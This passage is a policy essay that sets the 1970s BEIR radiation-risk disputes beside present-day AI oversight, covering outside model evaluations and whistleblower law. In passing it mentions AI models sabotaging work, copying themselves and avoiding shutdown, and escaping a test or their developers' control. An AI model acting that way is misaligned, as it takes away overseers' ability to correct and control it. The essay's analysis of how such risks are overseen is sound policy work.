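Edward Webster of Massachusetts General Hospital accepted the report's main findings but objected to the same step for the opposite reason, that it made the risk estimates too high. The curve that best fitted the Nagasaki deaths implied 0.4 extra deaths per million people per year for each rad at low doses. The group had raised this to 1.4 by borrowing from the leukemia data. Webster thought the preferred estimates would fall by a factor of about three without that adjustment, and two other members signed his comments.

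Nobody on the committee could have known how much of this argument depended on incorrect dose estimates. In the 1980s, physicists recalculated the radiation from the two bombs and found far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima than either side had assumed. That removed most of Rossi's explanation for the difference between the cities. Radford had warned that errors in the doses could distort the comparison, but he had used the same doses, so including both views on the panel did not prevent the error.

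### How far apart the estimates were

The committee calculated what would happen if a million Americans of all ages each received a single dose of 10 rads. About 163,800 of them would die of cancer anyway. Fabrikant (1980), in *The Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiation*, gives the additional deaths under each model:

| Dose-response model | Extra deaths if the added risk is a fixed amount each year | Extra deaths if the added risk is a percentage of the natural rate |
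|---|---|---|
| Linear (Radford) | 1,671 | 5,014 |
| Linear-quadratic (majority) | 766 | 2,255 |
| Quadratic (Rossi) | 95 | 276 |

The figures in the second column are higher because the natural cancer rate rises steeply with age. In each column, the linear estimate is about 18 times the quadratic one, which the report's summary rounds to an order of magnitude.

The compromise was less of a midpoint than its name suggests, because its curve was almost straight at low doses. In the curve that Webster describes, the linear and quadratic parts are equal at 116 rads, but the quadratic part supplies only about 8 percent of the risk at 10 rads and less than 1 percent at 1 rad. For the doses that regulators cared about, the majority had therefore adopted a straight line with roughly half of Radford's slope. This kept the linear shape Radford wanted while lowering the risk estimate, as Rossi wanted,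 and it still implied that no dose was safe.

The 18-fold gap also applies only at 10 rads. The quadratic estimate shrinks faster as the dose falls, so the gap would be about 180-fold for a single dose of 1 rad and about 1,000-fold at 170 millirem. The published range looked manageable partly because the committee gave no estimates for a single dose below 10 rads or a continuing dose below 1 rad a year. Some members thought reliable estimates were possible at lower doses, and Fabrikant says the committee never settled the matter.

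Radford preferred to count cases of cancer, including those that people survive. His best estimate was about 500 cases per million people per rad for men and 1,000 for women. Gofman and Tamplin had estimated 500 and 940. BEIR I had called their risk per rad several times too high, but eight years later Radford, the chairman of BEIR III, had arrived at much the same figures. The academy published his estimates, although his colleagues did not adopt them.

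### What publication achieved

Handler explained in his letter to the EPA how to use the three sets of numbers. An agency that wanted to be cautious could use the linear estimates, and one that wanted the scientists' best judgment could use the linear-quadratic ones. This was sensible because officials who chose a higher estimate out of caution would have to say so rather than present the choice as a finding. Handler was vaguer about the quadratic model, which he wrote that "other considerations" might favor.

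Publication also let other people use the disagreement. Sixty years later, critics were still accusing the 1956 panel of hiding how widely its members differed, an accusation nobody could make against BEIR III. Any specialist could check Rossi's graph against Radford's objections, and when the new bomb dose estimates arrived, it was clear which argument they weakened. Neither man had to leave his job or campaign from outside to get his estimate to the EPA.

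The disagreement continued. Mills expected a report that most scientists could not accept, and said the EPA would defend its own choice if it had to. He thought the agency would probably use the linear model for some types of radiation and the linear-quadratic for others. It had delayed new limits on radioactive emissions from industry while it waited for the report, which arrived more than a year late. Hilberg thought the rewrite had "simply confused the issue". Radford told Knudson that he would never serve on another academy committee.

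He came close to accusing the academy of acting politically. He said it disliked public controversy, did things "behind closed doors like a club", and had put his committee under enormous pressure to finish because the EPA's money had run out. Hilberg's account of the rewrite supports him, since it suggests that the group wanted a middle position first and then found a model to fit. Handler had told Knudson that splitting an uncertain range down the middle would be "a lie".

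The linear-quadratic model had support from animal experiments before anybody needed a compromise, and Fabrikant, who led the group's discussions, defended it on those grounds. But he also wrote that the BEIR reports differed from those of other committees mainly because of "constantly changing societal conditions and public attitudes", and only secondarily because of new data. In his December paper he added that some members had considered the linear position alarmist, and that it could have forced the EPA to adopt stricter standards. Rossi opened his dissent by warning that exaggerated risks could harm energy policy and medicine. The members plainly had the consequences in mind, but none of this shows that anyone outside the academy asked for a lower number.

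### What outsiders can see and say about AI

AI developers have no equivalent of the BEIR committees, which assessed radiation risk independently of the companies whose plants their findings could affect. A developer usually writes the risk assessment for its own model and decides which outsiders may examine it.

The testing group METR has had some of the best access. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's written reasoning and answered questions about how the company had trained it. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and there is no sign that it changed METR's conclusions, but readers cannot tell what METR would have written without that condition. The academy, by contrast, printed Radford's attack on it word for word. OpenAI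 has since agreed to let METR work on its premises.

In October 2025, Anthropic released a report on the risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, might sabotage people's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The company judged the risk very low but not negligible, and published reviews by METR and an internal team alongside the report. Both reviewers accepted the overall conclusion but doubted some of the arguments and evidence for it.

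This is a good precedent, because a weak argument may be wrong about the next model even if it was right about this one. But it is a fairly easy test of openness, since the reviewers agreed with the company on the main point and Claude Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months, so no release depended on their review. A closer parallel to BEIR III would be a reviewer publishing, before release, a risk estimate ten times the developer's.

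The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to demand an outside review matters because the Trust can use it even when Anthropic's managers don't want one.

Government institutes have a different weakness, because they can report a dangerous ability without having any power to hold back the product. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release, by agreement with the developers, and has staff who can understand the results. When it set out its approach in 2024, it said that it was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe. That caution is justified, since no test can prove a model safe, but it leaves the final judgment with the company.

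These evaluators cannot delay a release, but OpenAI said in September 2024 that its board's Safety and Security Committee could do so until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. The committee's members are directors of the organization whose product they are judging, and they depend largely on what its staff tell them. They also normally present a single position, so a director who thought the committee had approved a release too easily could publish a 28-page dissent only if the company chose to print it.

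### A structured debate about AI risk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict uncertain events, tried to narrow the disagreement about AI risk. It recruited 22 people who differed on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100. The concerned half were all specialists in the subject, and most of the skeptical half were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting other events.

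In the study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024), participants spent about two months reading each other's arguments, discussing them and revising their forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers should change somebody's mind.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. The final estimates still differed by a factor of about 170, nearly ten times the factor separating Radford and Rossi at 10 rads. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but the researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

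The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a huge fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned gave 40 percent. They mostly disagreed about how soon very powerful systems would arrive, whether society would have time to respond, and how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. Neither misunderstanding nor their forecasts for the next few years, which were fairly similar, explained much of the gap.

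The study cannot show what experts in general believe, because its 22 participants were chosen for their disagreement. A good record on questions about next year may not carry over to the year 2100. The forecasts also predate the rapid progress of the past three years, so both groups might answer differently today. The study's most useful product may be its list of cruxes. Radford and Rossi could wait for more data on deaths among the survivors and better estimates of their doses, but people who disagree about AI first have to agree on what evidence to wait for, and the list is a start.

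### What makes a panel worth having

The choice of members matters most when a panel has to judge a particular person's claim. BEIR I included a declared opponent of Gofman and Tamplin but no declared supporter. BEIR III had a strong advocate on each side, which ruined the press conference but produced a better record of the arguments. Handler then excluded both advocates from the rewrite, which made agreement easier but gave Radford grounds to reject the result. An AI developer could let the dissenting employee nominate one reviewer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. It could also have an outside body choose the chair.

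Reviewers also need the underlying data. Radford and Rossi could argue productively because they both had the survivors' records, broken down by dose. An evaluator who sees only a developer's summary can find a flaw in the reasoning but cannot discover that the test was bad. Access alone would not have revealed the faulty bomb doses used in BEIR III, so the data should also go to people who have reason to doubt the methods used to produce them.

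Reviewers' freedom to publish has to include freedom to disagree about the conclusion. A developer can reasonably remove instructions for making a weapon, and should say where it has removed something, but it has much less justification for requiring its approval of the reviewer's opinion. A publication deadline would also help, since a dissent that appears a year late, as BEIR III's did, is little use to anyone deciding about a model the company will replace within months.

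The academy could meet all these conditions and still be unable to make an agency respond. The government published BEIR I with a notice that committed it to nothing, and the EPA was free to choose among BEIR III's numbers or ignore them. Officials were right to keep the decision, because the committees had no authority to decide what risk the public should bear. But an official who has to explain in writing why a reviewer is wrong may discover that the reviewer is right. An AI developer should write that explanation before the release.

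## Whistleblower law and reporting to the authorities

An employer can still punish an employee whose objection has been published. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation against people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, usually to a manager or a government agency. Most of these laws protect reports that somebody has broken a rule, for example by falsifying an inspection record. Gofman and Tamplin's complaint fits such laws poorly because it was about a dose limit that nuclear plants obeyed. An AI researcher's complaint that her company's risk threshold is too high has the same problem, because the company was free to set that threshold.

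### What a nuclear worker has to show

Congress passed the main whistleblower protection for American nuclear workers, now known as section 211, in November 1978 as an amendment to the Energy Reorganization Act. The U.S. Code's *Employee protection* bars employers from dismissing or penalizing a worker for reporting an alleged violation of nuclear law, refusing to take part in one, or testifying about the law to Congress or in an official proceeding. A catch-all clause also protects "any other action to carry out the purposes" of the law. Congress extended the section to Energy Department contractors in 1992, and to the department itself and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005.

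A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. The Ninth Circuit (2017), a federal appeals court, listed what the worker must show: that section 211 protects what the worker did, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then acted against the worker, and that the circumstances link the employer's action to what the worker did. The worker's report only has to be "a contributing factor", so it can be one reason among several. The employer can still win, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. A worker who wins gets the job back with back pay, and the department can add damages. If the department takes more than a year to decide, the worker can usually go to federal court.

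These rules of evidence would have helped Tamplin, because Livermore would have had to prove that it would have moved the same people even if he had never spoken. But he would first have had to show that the law protected what he said. His Senate testimony might have qualified, since section 211 covers testimony to Congress about any provision of the Atomic Energy Act. Whether his talks in Vermont and Minnesota would have qualified is less clear.

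Section 211 also requires the NRC to judge safety separately from the employment dispute. The NRC may not delay action on a serious hazard because the Labor Department is investigating a retaliation complaint, and it may not treat a finding that nobody retaliated as evidence that the hazard does not exist.

### A difference of opinion about severity

Section 211 gives weaker protection to employees who dispute how serious a known problem is. At Energy Northwest, a power company in Washington State, an employee, Sanders, objected to the severity level on an internal report about a breach of access badge rules. He later sued the company for retaliation. The Ninth Circuit held that section 211 did not cover his objection, because a single difference of opinion about one existing report was too remote from "a concrete, ongoing safety concern" (*Sanders v. Energy Northwest*, 2016, summarized by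 Justia).

Judge Graber dissented, arguing that the majority had wrongly narrowed the law when it rejected the claim on the grounds that managers had not overlooked, neglected or concealed the problem. The law firm Pillsbury (2016) noted that the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case and that other appeals courts had also ruled that some conduct falls outside the section.

The decision is a bad sign for anyone who objects to a risk threshold. Sanders disagreed with how his employer had ranked a problem it already knew about, which is roughly what Gofman and Tamplin did with the 170-millirem guide. Their objection was much more serious than one about badges, and they repeated it many times, so a court might have treated them better. Guidance from the NRC's own lawyers uses a more generous test, which is whether the employee took some action "to raise or advance a nuclear safety concern".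 But an employee deciding whether to speak cannot know which reading a judge will prefer.

### Millstone

Compensating individual workers may do little to change a workplace where managers keep punishing them. At the Millstone nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut, the owner's own studies had found since 1991 that managers did not fix problems properly and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. The NRC confirmed many of the employees' complaints and cited the company for violations, but the problems continued. Over ten years, the agency received an average of 42 allegations a year about the site. Its reviewers took this as a sign that the company's program for handling concerns was not working.

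All three reactors were already shut down on October 24, 1996, when the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) made fair treatment of staff a condition of restarting them. The company had 60 days to produce a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. It also had to hire an outside overseer, approved by the NRC, whose members had never been involved in the activities they would check.

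The overseer had free access to the site, surveyed the staff and investigated claims of harassment. It reported at least quarterly to the NRC and the company at the same time, and the company had to respond to each recommendation. If a worker did not want to take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseer had to accept it and pass it to the NRC.

The company hired Little Harbor Consultants, and Unit 3 restarted in July 1998. The following January, the NRC's senior staff official, Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*, recommended ending the oversight. He reported that allegations to the NRC had fallen substantially over the previous four to five months and that employee surveys were positive. The company's contract with Little Harbor barred the consultants from doing other work for the owner until a year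 after the order ended, so that they would not write favorable reports to win more business. Travers did not object to dropping that clause because Little Harbor had been suitably critical. That may have been true, but dropping it could lead future overseers of troubled plants to hope for the same exception.

In *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999), the NRC announced a new inquiry into dismissals from 1996, after its inspector general questioned how the agency had handled complaints about them. The NRC also issued a notice of violation in a case involving the demotion of two supervisors.

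The order worked better than years of citations mainly because the company could not run its reactors until the NRC was satisfied. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner, while the fine for its many safety problems was $2.1 million, then a record. Neither California's nor New York's AI law lets a regulator hold back a model because its developer's staff are afraid to speak up.

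### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also follow their own published safety frameworks, and can owe up to $1 million each time they fail to. They can change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes a company's risk threshold binding but does not set how strict it must be.

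California already protected any employee who reported a violation of the law to the government or to a responsible person at work. SB 53 gave AI staff more violations to report, including a breach of the company's framework or a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

Protection is much narrower for reporting a danger when nobody has broken the law. It applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thinks this could include most people whose work relates to safety or only a few specialists, and its *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a court may have to decide. Lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to a California Legislature analysis, although AI companies often hire contractors to test models.

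A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger." The law defines such a risk as one that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

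The single-incident requirement would have excluded the harm that Gofman and Tamplin warned about, because 17,000 cancers scattered across a country every year do not come from one incident. SB 53 also sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. The risk only has to be "foreseeable and material", and people who disagree about acceptable risk will often disagree about what is material.

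A large developer must let covered employees report such dangers anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. LawAI points out that an employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Somebody with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

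The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, compared OpenAI's reporting policy with these duties in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It found that the policy met the core requirements but did not explicitly promise the monthly updates or quarterly reports. OpenAI may provide both in practice. The policy also did not restrict who could use the anonymous channel, which goes further than SB 53 requires.

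If a covered employee sues, the test is much like the one in section 211. The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company then needs clear and convincing evidence of an independent reason. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would scare other staff out of speaking up. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which LawAI reasonably considers too little to deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

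### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, without whistleblower protections of its own. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March removed a section covering employees, contractors and company officers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the removal to an earlier amendment, but both report that the final law has no such protections.

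The same amendments deleted a ban on releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under that ban, an employee who reported that a release was too risky would have been alleging a violation, and the state would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Staff in New York still have the state's general whistleblower law, which, according to LawAI, protects contractors and covers reports of serious dangers to public health or safety even when no one has broken a law.

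The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law. Transformer reports that the EU's AI Act added protections for whistleblowers who work with AI companies, and that a secure tool for reporting concerns opened in November 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, runs the tool. The AI Act requires the developers of those models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so an employee in Europe could argue that releasing a model with weak safeguards breached EU law.

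US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not the company had broken a law. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), it would also cover reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal a model, and employees could not sign these rights away. A contract like OpenAI's old exit agreement could not override them.

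In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress had not enacted them by August 20, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. All three authors campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, and Koch leads AIWI.

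They use the Hugging Face break-in to show why the wording matters. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test and warned the government. SB 53 covers an unsupervised cyberattack only if the employee reasonably expected more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The federal bill has no such minimum.

### An engineer objects to a lawful release

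Suppose an engineer thinks a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone carry out a biological attack that kills hundreds of people. Her company ran the tests in its framework, added the required safeguards, reported the results honestly and released the model. Her managers accept her estimate but think the benefits justify it. She finds the risk intolerable and wants to tell the government.

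| Law that applies to her | Does it protect her report? |
|---|---|
| SB 53, if she is a covered employee | Probably, if a court considers a 1 in 1,000 chance material and the danger specific and substantial |
| SB 53 and California's general law, if she is not | No, unless she reasonably believes that the company broke a law |
| RAISE Act | No, though New York's general law might protect her |
| EU law | Only if she can present the weak safeguards as a possible breach |
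| Federal bill, if Congress passes it | Probably, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Section 211, if she had a similar dispute at a nuclear plant | Doubtful after Sanders |

An AI company employee's legal position in California depends heavily on her job. A biosecurity tester would have a good claim to be a covered employee under SB 53. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have been one, although he was worried about the same kind of catastrophe. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly protect an employee who warned the public instead of the authorities, as Coxon did when he resigned.

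An engineer without legal protection has a strong reason to look for a violation to report. She might tell the state that an overconfident sentence in the company's risk report is materially false, or say that the company misled its investors. The Supreme Court has held that a main federal law on financial whistleblowing does not protect people who report only inside the company, so she might have to take the investor claim outside it. In either case she would have to accuse her colleagues of dishonesty when her disagreement with them is about risk. Gofman's dispute with the Commission became much harder to settle once he was calling its officials liars, and if the law protects only accusations, other people could end up making them too.

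Whistleblower protection would not guarantee that anyone examined the engineer's argument. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, lacks clear power to make a company change its practices. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to answer the engineer, whereas the regulator eventually had to answer Tamplin after he petitioned the government over hot particles in 1974.

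It will also be hard to see how often people use the new routes. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must send lawmakers an anonymized yearly summary of the reports reviewed.

One recent dismissal shows a gap in these laws. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell from the timing alone who is right. If she had sued, the burden of proof in SB 53 could have helped her, but only if her warning counted as protected. A danger to children from an ordinary product would rarely meet the law's definition of catastrophe.

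### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to worry about broad protection. Bullock and Arnold warn that a law without limits might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. A public description of how a model helps with a cyberattack could also teach people to carry one out. The federal bill therefore protects reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials, but not to journalists or watchdog groups. SB 53 is similar, and directs state officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before they pass a report to another part of government.

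These are good reasons to limit who receives a report, but they do not explain why SB 53 protects so few people when they report a danger. A contractor who writes to the attorney general reveals no more to competitors than a covered employee who sends the same letter. The 50-casualty threshold does not protect secrets either, since a report about a smaller danger may contain fewer secrets.

LawAI offers a better reason for the narrow definition, which is that specialists are likely to make better-informed reports. A small state office could struggle with hundreds of vague warnings. But people outside the safety team may see dangers that the specialists miss, and an agency can sort reports by quality if it has enough experts. The NRC handled an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone alone, though it had many engineers who understood reactors.

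Protecting public statements is harder to justify, because nobody can take back a secret once it is out. But Transformer reported that most whistleblowers go to the media only after raising a concern informally and then trying an official channel. A law could require those steps before it protects a public statement, and could exclude technical details from that protection. The engineer could then tell the public that her company had knowingly accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass murder, without explaining how anyone might carry it out.
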